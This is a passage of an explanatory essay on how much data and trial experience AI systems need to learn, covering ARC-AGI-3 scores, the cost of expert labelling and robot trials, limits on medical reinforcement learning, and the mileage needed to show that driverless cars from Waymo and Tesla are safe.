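The benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures how efficiently a player learns something new. In each of its 135 small games, the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. An AI receives only a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

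ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for each level that the AI completes:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is ten actions, an AI scores 100% for taking ten, 25% for taking 20, and 1% for taking 100. The maximum for a level is 115%, so an efficient level can make up for a slightly inefficient one. Later levels count for more, and the fifth has five times the weight of the first. An AI that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most 66.7% on that game. The final score is the average over all games, up to 100%.

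The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public. At least two people solved each game, which is why ARC Prize calls the benchmark fully solvable by humans. But on the 25 public games, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. A score of 100% is therefore better than a typical person would achieve.

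| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The first two scores come from Zeng and colleagues, and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and the 70.3% from Mowshowitz's separate review of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for that model, but Faisal (2026) explains in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score required an adapted setup. *Results* also lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, probably with an adapted setup too.

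The setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, a model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compresses long histories. The Decoder attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the loss of its reasoning after every action. The standard setup makes it easier to compare models from different companies, but the adapted one seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

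Zeng and colleagues found that a better procedure could greatly raise a model's score without changing its weights. They had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. The higher score includes second attempts, with more reasoning, at games where it first scored below 80.

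With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. Astra kept compact notes on the objects, their positions and the rules, much as EMPA does. Its training had prepared it to invent its own language for describing games, so nobody had to give it one.

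A pretrained model can therefore learn some unfamiliar tasks from less experience than people need, which is strong evidence against the idea that neural networks always need far more trials. But this comparison includes only experience with the new tasks, not the vast amount of data the model had already trained on. If that data included many similar games, some of Astra's efficiency on the new ones came from earlier practice.

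The score also counts only actions, so it leaves out the computation behind them, and GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but says it is unknown how robust the model's ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas a kitchen or a busy road is much less predictable.

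### Whether the marginal gap is real

The knowledge people gain from evolution, childhood and the senses might explain why a model needs trillions of tokens to reach the starting point of an educated adult. Dwarkesh's strongest argument is that this knowledge doesn't explain why the model then needs hundreds of experts to learn each new skill.

The LessWrong essay replies that a good pretrained model often does learn from very little. It can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once, or follow a project's coding conventions after seeing a few files. This is in-context learning, in which the model adapts without changing its weights. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this claim, because the models learned new rules during a game.

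But in-context learning doesn't fully answer Dwarkesh. A person who learns a programming language this week still knows it next month, while a model with fixed weights has to rely on its notes or read the documentation again. The games also respond to every action, so a model can test a guess immediately, whereas someone who drafts a merger agreement may wait weeks to hear that a clause was badly written, and may never learn why.

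On the other hand, although developers' spending on expert data is good evidence that more data still helps, it is weak evidence of how much a model needs to reach basic competence. A company that sells a model to millions of customers can profit from a small improvement in reliability, even if it takes thousands of extra examples. A new employee would usually start work long before becoming that reliable.

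The disagreement also concerns how much computation a more efficient learner would need. Byrnes suspects that a very different algorithm could be trained to human-level intelligence, and run, on a single gaming graphics chip. He says he bases this mainly on how much calculation he thinks the brain does, and only partly on sample efficiency. According to the LessWrong essay, training will probably take at least 1,000 times as much computation as the best such chip can provide, because most known ways to save data use more calculation. Dwarkesh's argument doesn't depend on either view, because people could be on a different scaling curve whether their method takes more calculation or less.

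A fairer test of the marginal gap would be to give a pretrained model and a new employee the same instructions, examples and corrections for an unfamiliar job, and compare their work after each correction. Testing both again a month later would show how much each had retained.

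## What labels and physical trials cost

Sample inefficiency is a practical problem when labels or trials are expensive or dangerous. If anyone can label a photo in five seconds, 10,000 labels cost a few hundred dollars. If each label takes a lawyer an hour at $150, the same number costs $1.5 million. Trials vary even more, since some use only a few cents of computing time and others can kill a patient.

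### The price of an ordinary label

Suppose the packing house pays a worker $20 an hour to label apple photos, and each photo takes five seconds. The worker labels 720 photos an hour, so each label costs just under three cents. The next table applies this price to the sorter whose error halves with each sevenfold increase in data.

| Error rate | Labels needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10,000 | $280 |
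| 4% | 72,000 | $2,000 |
| 2% | 525,000 | $15,000 |
| 1% | 3.8 million | $106,000 |

A large fruit company could afford even the last row. The same curve would be ruinous if each label took an expert ten minutes.

Pay for this work varies widely. *TIME* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Specialist platforms now advertise much higher rates. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026 and a typical range of $35 to $150, based on 3,262 advertised rates. The median for coding work is $60 an hour in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026).

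Experts can earn several times that. In October, recruiters offered up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

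Advertised pay varies widely between platforms, even within one field. For law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists a median of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The jobs may require quite different skills, so a developer wouldn't necessarily get the same labels at the lower rate. Advertised rates also overstate what some workers earn. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, describes low wages, time spent waiting for work and unpaid training among data workers in the United States.

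### Labelling 128,000 photographs of eyes

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Retinal Fundus Photographs* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues trained a network on 128,175 images to detect the condition. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each image three to seven times.

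The cost of such a project is

images × readings per image × hours per reading × hourly pay

If a reading takes one minute and the reader earns $150 an hour, each reading costs $2.50. Reading every image three times would then cost about $960,000, and reading each seven times would cost about $2.2 million. Both the time and the pay are assumptions, and doubling either would double the total.

More than one doctor needs to read each image because doctors often disagree. A majority vote settles the label, but it can be wrong. *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) compared such votes with the verdicts of three retina specialists who discussed each case until they agreed. The ophthalmologists' majority vote missed about 16% of the cases that the specialists judged to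 be moderate or worse.

Having readers discuss their disagreements adds a lot to the cost of labeling. Suppose three readers disagree on one in five of 128,175 images and discuss each of those for five minutes. This adds 15 minutes of paid time for each of 25,635 images, or about 6,400 hours in total. The three original readings of all the images took just as long, so the total cost doubles to $1.9 million.

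Krause and colleagues took a cheaper approach, keeping the ordinary grades for most of the training and using a small set of agreed verdicts to tune the model. They also used sharper images. With both changes, the model's chance of ranking a random eye with moderate or worse disease above a random eye without it rose from 93.4% to 98.6%. Because they made the changes together, the better labels may account for only part of the gain.

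Rare diseases raise the price of each useful image. If a disease affects one patient in a thousand, finding one case takes about 1,000 random images. Finding 1,000 cases would cost $2.5 million, even with only one reading per image. A hospital can save most of this by searching its records for patients who already have the diagnosis, but that search leaves out patients whose disease doctors missed, who are the people a screening system is supposed to find.

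### The market for expert examples

Developers of language models buy much of their expert data from specialist companies. One of the largest, Mercor, has a network of more than five million experts. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier, as Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*.

Mercor's annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, passed $2 billion in June. Because the company is growing fast, that figure is much higher than what customers have actually paid. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% from a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a summary of a report by The Information. About 91% of it came from companies that develop AI models.

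Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million in those six months. At $50 an hour, that would buy about eight million hours of work, equivalent to about 8,000 people working full time over the same period, and at $100 an hour it would buy half as much. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives a figure of about $10 billion for the whole industry.

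Some of this money pays for sample answers, which a model learns to imitate, and some pays for rubrics, which are checklists for grading a model's attempts. For example, a rubric for a merger contract might award two points for limiting the seller's liability and take away five for naming the wrong company. A program, often another language model, can then apply the rubric to any number of attempts.

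Experts also help build RL environments, in which a model can practise a whole job. In invertedpassion's example, the job is to analyse a buyout of a foreign company with borrowed money. An expert in such deals designs confidential documents, the spreadsheets an analyst would use and the criteria for success. The model then does the analysis, gets a score and tries again. Developers buy thousands of these environments.

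The software inside an environment has to behave like the program it copies. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that builds copies of programs such as Excel, Salesforce and Slack for AI agents to practise on. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, compares these copies to a flight simulator. Deeptune's team had recreated hundreds of business applications in two years.

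An environment is expensive to build but cheap to reuse. If an expert spends 40 hours building one at $150 an hour, it costs $6,000, and a thousand cost $6 million. A model that makes 500 attempts in each makes half a million attempts, so the expert time costs $12 per attempt. Paying experts to spend half an hour grading each attempt would instead cost $37.5 million. Developers are willing to pay so much for rubrics and environments because they turn a limited amount of expert time into many automatically graded trials.

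### Why a physical trial can't be sped up

One robot making a million 10-second attempts would need about 116 days without a break. At that pace, DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts at mathematics, coding and logic problems would take 613 days. But a computer can run thousands of such attempts at once, and a company with more chips can finish sooner. Extra chips don't make physical events, such as an apple falling, happen any faster.

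Ten robots could finish the million attempts in 12 days, but the company would have to buy, house and maintain them all, while copying a program costs almost nothing by comparison.

The 116 days also leave out the time needed to reset between attempts. A program can reset a simulated problem instantly and exactly, but after a real attempt, a person or machine has to put the apple back. If this takes another ten seconds, the million attempts take 231 days. Many failures also bruise the apple, which then has to be replaced.

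Supervision and repairs add to the cost. A robot runs for about 5,600 hours in 231 days. Paying someone $20 an hour to watch it the whole time costs $111,000, or about $11,100 per robot if that person can watch ten. If one attempt in 10,000 breaks a $500 part, repairs cost another $50,000. Less obviously, wear gradually makes the earliest recordings a less accurate guide to what the arm will do, because the same movement holds an apple less firmly as the rubber on the gripper smooths over.

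Around 2016, a few research groups ran large numbers of physical trials to teach robots to pick things up. In *Supersizing Self-supervision* (Pinto and Gupta, 2016), a robot made 50,000 attempts over 700 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning and Large-Scale Data Collection* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016), between six and 14 robot arms at Google made over 800,000 attempts in two months. Even if only six arms had been running throughout, each would have made about 2,200 attempts a day, a quarter of what non-stop 10-second attempts would allow.

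In 2018, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues published *QT-Opt*, which used a form of Q-learning, so it could reuse old attempts. After learning from 580,000 recorded grasps, their arm picked up unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. Another 28,000 attempts, made with the policy it was learning, raised this to 96%. The arm thus learned most of its skill from old recordings, but fresh practice corrected mistakes that couldn't be found from the recordings alone.

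Grasping suits this approach unusually well. A robot arm can detect whether it is holding something, so nobody has to label the result, and it can drop the object back in the bin to start again. Few household tasks are as convenient; a robot practising cracking eggs, for example, needs a new egg for each attempt and someone to clean up.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known estimate of how much robot data is missing. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest set of remote-controlled robot demonstrations reported by then held about one year of data. At that rate of collection, he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to give a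 robot as much training data as ChatGPT.

Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words. A person who reads 250 words a minute without stopping reads 131 million words a year, and would need about 114,000 years to read all 15 trillion.

The waiting time is much less certain, because it assumes that collection never speeds up. The amount of robot data would grow 100,000-fold in about 17 years if it doubled every year, or in five years if it grew tenfold every year. Collection has sped up. Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot data, or about 11 years' worth, in less than a year, according to IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*. By June 2026, Dwarkesh was writing about millions of hours of demonstrations. One million hours is 114 years, which would reduce the gap from 100,000-fold to under 900-fold. The real change was probably smaller, because his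 figure seems to cover the whole field while Goldberg's covers one dataset.

The size of the gap also depends on the unit. An hour of reading covers about 20,000 tokens, or 60 kilobytes, while an hour of compressed video can easily take up a gigabyte. Measured in bytes, a year of video from a single robot camera comes to about 9 terabytes and the text to 60, so the gap shrinks to a factor of about seven. Bytes are no better a measure than Goldberg's, since most of them are repetitive, but the change shows that we can conclude little from the ratio alone.

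It is also unclear whether robots need as much data as chatbots. Much of a chatbot's training text covers subjects a kitchen robot doesn't need, such as case law, and a robot's developer can start from a model that has already learned from text and images. Goldberg's estimate is most useful as a warning that robotics has no equivalent of the internet. Nobody had been recording robots' movements for other reasons, so companies have to pay for almost every hour of data.

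Goldberg expects data to solve the problem eventually. For the next few years, he recommends combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and can collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has built parcel-sorting machines that need human help a few times an hour, when they drop a parcel. In four years they sorted over 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data (200,000 hours, according to a talk abstract from MIT LIDS), or about seven seconds per parcel. Customers paid for the sorting, so the company earned money from its trials.

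This method only works if the robot is already useful enough for customers to pay for it, and the data it collects mostly covers the job it already does. Goldberg suggests moving step by step to related jobs, as Ambi did from sorting parcels to stacking them.

Other roboticists are divided over whether to collect more data or do more engineering, and *Robots are not ready to steal our jobs* describes a published debate among researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich. Technology executives Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang are far more optimistic than Goldberg. According to The Robot Report, they believe that the approach behind chatbots could produce humanoid surgeons and factory workers within a few years. The researcher Ege Erdil makes a more modest forecast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He expects AI in 2027 to be able to control robots that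 do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

### Why medicine limits exploration

A reinforcement learning system learns by sometimes trying actions that it estimates are worse than the best one found so far. If the system chooses drug doses, some patients will get a dose that it estimates is worse for them. Doctors may compare treatments in a clinical trial, but only with consent, ethical review and real uncertainty about which is better. They also stop the trial early if one group is clearly being harmed.

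Such trials need many patients for each question they are used to answer. Suppose 20% of patients die with one treatment and 18% with another. A standard trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing two options at a single point in treatment therefore takes about 12,000 patients, and an RL system might have to choose among 25 options every few hours.

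Researchers have therefore tried to learn from past records. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, did this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and treatments into 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Their system learned from about 17,000 intensive-care stays which combinations tended to precede survival. In records from other hospitals, patients who had received roughly the doses it recommended died least often.

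That doesn't prove the recommended doses would save lives. Doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die, so a high dose can look dangerous even when it helps. A program can correct for how sick a patient was only if the record shows it, and a doctor may have acted on grey skin or laboured breathing without writing it down.

Large collections of records can also contain little evidence about a new policy. Suppose doctors chose the recommended combination one time in four. The chance that a patient received it at ten steps in a row is 0.25^10, or about one in a million, so 17,000 patients would probably include no complete example. *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) warns about both problems and advises researchers to check how many patients received treatment similar to what a system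 recommends.

Medical records are most useful where doctors already treat similar patients differently for reasons that have little to do with the patients. Researchers can also use them to identify treatments that are probably bad and to choose which two options to compare in a trial. Records can't show the effect of a dose that nobody has given.

### Spreading the cost over many uses

Offices use AI despite these costs because, as Dwarkesh argues, a developer can spread the cost of training a model over billions of uses. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, because they could work on only one project at a time.

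The argument depends on how often people use the skill. Suppose training costs F, each use saves s compared with paying a person, and a mistake that costs c occurs with probability q. The number of uses needed to recover the cost is

N = F / (s − q × c)

Suppose a developer spends $5 million to teach a model to match invoices with payments. Each use saves $2, but one in a hundred causes a mistake that costs $50 to fix, so the average net saving is $1.50 per use. The developer needs about 3.3 million uses to recover the $5 million, which takes 24 days at 50 million uses a year. The table compares this with three other invented cases.

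| Task | Training cost | Uses a year | Net saving per use | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices, for thousands of companies | $5 million | 50 million | $1.50 | 24 days |
| Preparing a rare kind of court filing | $5 million | 2,000 | $200 | 12.5 years |
| Sorting apples at one packing house | $200,000 | 5 million | $0.01 | 4 years |
| Checking claims under rules that change every year | $5 million | 20,000 | $150 | 1.7 years |

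Court filings are too rare to justify the cost, even though automating one saves far more than automating an invoice. The apple sorter might pay off, but only if the lighting, machinery and apple varieties stay the same for four years. The claims checker never breaks even because the rules change first.

Even for common tasks, mistakes can cost more than the system saves. If a wrong match cost $500 instead of $50, the expected loss from mistakes would be $5 per use, more than the $2 saved, so more uses would increase the total loss. Driving and surgery are also common, but a company can't recover its costs there until mistakes are extremely rare.

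The calculation also shows why the amount of data a model needs to learn one more task matters more than the total used to train it. If a pretrained model could learn the court filing from $5,000 worth of examples, it would break even after 25 uses. Rare tasks are uneconomical to automate only when each one needs a lot of new data, and in-context learning already avoids that need for some of them.

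Local differences are common enough that companies sell ways to handle them. Riley reports that Adarsh Hiremath, one of Mercor's two chief executives, said a model can do well on a public test and still fail on a particular business's systems, policies and unusual cases. Mercor builds a separate test for each business customer and uses it as the starting point for further training. It expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Hiremath has a financial interest in this claim, but Mercor's plan makes sense only if many businesses need their own data.

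Developers have concentrated on some kinds of work far more than others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that only 208 of 923 occupations have a task covered by at least five questions across 29 AI tests. These include 29 of the 36 computing and mathematics occupations but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. These counts measure developers' attention rather than models' ability, since a model may still do well at work that nobody has tested.

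### Whether AI will find better ways to learn

In his June essay, Dwarkesh wrote that AI companies plan to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers solve sample inefficiency. He left open whether this would work. He was also willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than when he wrote the essay, largely because AI would complement their work.

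By November he was much more confident in the plan. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He now expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

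The main reason was mathematics, where AI had gone from failing school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. Dwarkesh argues that AI research is similar, because much of it consists of trying combinations of known ideas and measuring whether they work. He also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which concluded that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that Anthropic's use of AI probably explained most of the increase.

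In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still says that models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor. He has only changed his mind about how soon AI research will close this gap.

Cindy Wu objects that someone has to define what counts as progress before AI can optimize it, and that this takes costly data and environments. Dwarkesh replies that some measures already exist, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. He also paid for a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and that the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do that work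 without expertise in law or medicine, so AI could plausibly take it over.

That is decent evidence about pretraining but weaker evidence about the later stages, where developers still pay lawyers and doctors. AI may reduce those costs too. For example, invertedpassion expects agents to speed up the interviews in which experts explain their work.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that a shortage of human data would slow progress, perhaps making every step take 50% longer. But it argues that progress would still accelerate if every step is delayed by the same proportion and each would otherwise be faster than the last. The argument relies partly on models producing their own high-quality data through RL, which is easiest where a program can check the results. Erdil expects slower change, with a median forecast of 2040 for full automation.

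A better learning method would help robots a great deal. If it cut the million apple-sorting attempts to 10,000, at 20 seconds each including resets, one arm could finish in 56 hours instead of 231 days. It would help less with the trial comparing two sepsis treatments, which needs about 12,000 patients mainly because people who get the same treatment have different outcomes. A better analysis could reduce that number somewhat by predicting each patient's risk more accurately.

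## Why showing that a system is safe takes so many trials

If a car could learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager does, training it would cost very little, but showing that it was safe would still cost almost as much as it does now. Serious crashes are so rare that measuring how often they happen takes an enormous number of miles.

The bound for supervised learning adds the labels needed to choose a rule to the labels needed to check it. In the earlier example with 1,000-bit rules and 1% error, choosing a rule took about 69,300 labels and checking it took only 300, so an apple sorter takes few labels to check. Good assumptions reduce only the number of labels needed to choose a rule. For a car, the acceptable error rate has to be closer to one in 100 million than one in 100, and checking alone takes hundreds of millions of trials.

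### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record can't rule out with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a robot arm moves 300 apples without bruising any, its bruising rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because an arm with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of bruising none. This upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of apples moved. If the arm bruises one apple, the 3 becomes 4.7, and if it bruises two, it becomes 6.3.

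The rule assumes that trials are independent, that they resemble the conditions the system will work in, and that the system stays the same throughout.

### How many miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, did this calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it is at least this safe, a fleet needs

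3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

Most fleets that are at least as safe as human drivers would fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe would average three deaths over that distance, and one twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of having none. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is safe if it has some failures.

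| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row comes from

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²

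where h is the human rate and λ is the fleet's. The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. Showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

The arithmetic behind these figures is correct, though a stricter version of the test, which bases the allowance for chance on the human rate, requires about 13 billion miles instead of 11 billion. Large improvements take far fewer miles to prove. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have about an 87% chance of passing a test that allows at most two deaths in 578 million miles.

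Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. That still holds, but companies can now collect the miles much faster after release. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, had covered more than 220 million miles by the end of March and added about 50 million in the next three months, roughly nine times the pace of RAND's hypothetical fleet. Passengers and other road users were exposed to whatever risk remained while Waymo gathered this evidence.

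### What Waymo's miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. But according to Humanoid Liability, an unoccupied Waymo was in a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025. The RAND calculation counts fatal crashes no matter who caused them, and one raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

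Less severe outcomes are common enough to compare. The counts below follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over this distance, so a difference of one or two deaths could easily be luck, unlike the difference of 841 injury crashes. But a reduction in injuries implies a similar reduction in deaths only if the machine's crashes have a similar mix of severities to human drivers' crashes. A car could avoid most ordinary collisions and still fail badly in some rare situation. The large drop in serious injuries makes this less likely, but that drop is based on only three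 Waymo crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made an independent comparison. For *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), three researchers read reports of 977 incidents involving driverless or test vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Of the 736 crashes they kept, 22% met or possibly met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The judgements were subjective, but this approach avoids comparing all of Waymo's crashes, however minor, with only the human crashes that were reported to the police.

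### Disputes about the human baseline

Injury crashes are harder to count for human drivers than for self-driving cars. Human drivers fail to report about a third of them to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would fall to about 74%. The exact size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but Waymo's crash rate is lower with or without the correction.

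Location matters more. Waymo weights its baseline towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used rates for whole urban areas. For San Francisco, Waymo gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a 35% reduction in crashes that people would report. The periods and types of crash also differ, so the baseline can't explain the whole gap. But busy streets have more crashes, so a citywide average probably makes a taxi that drives mostly on them look less safe than it is.

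People also disagree about which human drivers to compare self-driving cars with, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for all human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than for recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. A baseline for sober, attentive drivers is much harder to build because nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive. The comparison is also limited because Waymo's cars stay on roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

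The human crash rate also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted, since a crash between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo cites national figures of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The higher figure is the fair one to compare with a company's crash rate, because a company records a crash whenever one of its cars is involved. RAND's baseline lacks this correction, which would somewhat reduce the 275 million miles required.

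Comparisons that ignore fault probably understate how well Waymo drives, because even a perfect driver can't prevent every collision. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and Teoh and colleagues found that its cars seldom hit the vehicle ahead. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes and found that many involved bad mistakes by other drivers.

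### Tesla's three records

Tesla has a much larger total, but nearly all of it comes from customers who must watch the road while using its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software. Its robotaxis first ran with safety monitors on board, whom Tesla began removing in January 2026.

| Tesla vehicles | Human supervision | Miles | Crash record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' cars | Driver at the wheel | Over 10 billion | One major collision per 5.3 million miles, by Tesla's count |
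| Robotaxis, to January 2026 | Safety monitor in the car | About 800,000 | 14 crashes |
| Robotaxis, to September 2026 | Nobody in the driver's seat or monitoring from inside | Almost 2 million | 24 crashes |

The first row, from Electrek, measures the combined safety of the driver and the software. If the driver grabs the wheel in time, the record shows no crash, although the software alone might have had one. Tesla compares its figure with one major collision per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, but experts object that Tesla counts the two kinds of crash differently. According to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026), the company's driver-assistance systems accounted for 236 crashes in July, four of them fatal. That number is hard to interpret without the miles driven that month.

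The 14 crashes with monitors, described in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026), show how much the choice of baseline can change a comparison with human drivers. Fortune (2026) calculates that the crash rate was four times the human rate if Tesla's estimate of how often people crash is used, and eight times if a federal estimate of one crash per 500,000 miles is used. The federal estimate appears to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles. If the human rate is taken as 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, the ratio is about five. It might be lower still if some of the 14 crashes were too minor for a human driver to report.

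In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief said that the company's driverless robotaxis had covered 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even a perfect record over that distance would show only that such incidents happen less than once every 127,000 miles. If "notable" meant an airbag deployment, human drivers in Waymo's cities would have a 54% chance of driving that far without one.

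*Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the fleet had passed a million driverless miles by 3 September, and *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026) puts the total at almost two million by the end of that month. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. At least one sent somebody to hospital. In three crashes since January, an operator was steering the car remotely, so this record doesn't measure the software alone either.

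Crashes per mile fell, which suggests that safety is improving, although Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, takes these numbers as evidence that it is getting worse. The cars had 18 crashes in roughly their first million miles and six in the next million. Both counts are small, and the mix of streets may have changed.

Even this much analysis isn't possible for many companies, because they must report crashes to the federal government but not how far their cars drove. Among the companies IIHS studied, only Waymo published its driverless mileage. According to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026), Tesla's new Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service. Nobody can tell whether that is a high rate without knowing how far those cars drove.

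### New software, new cities and new hospitals

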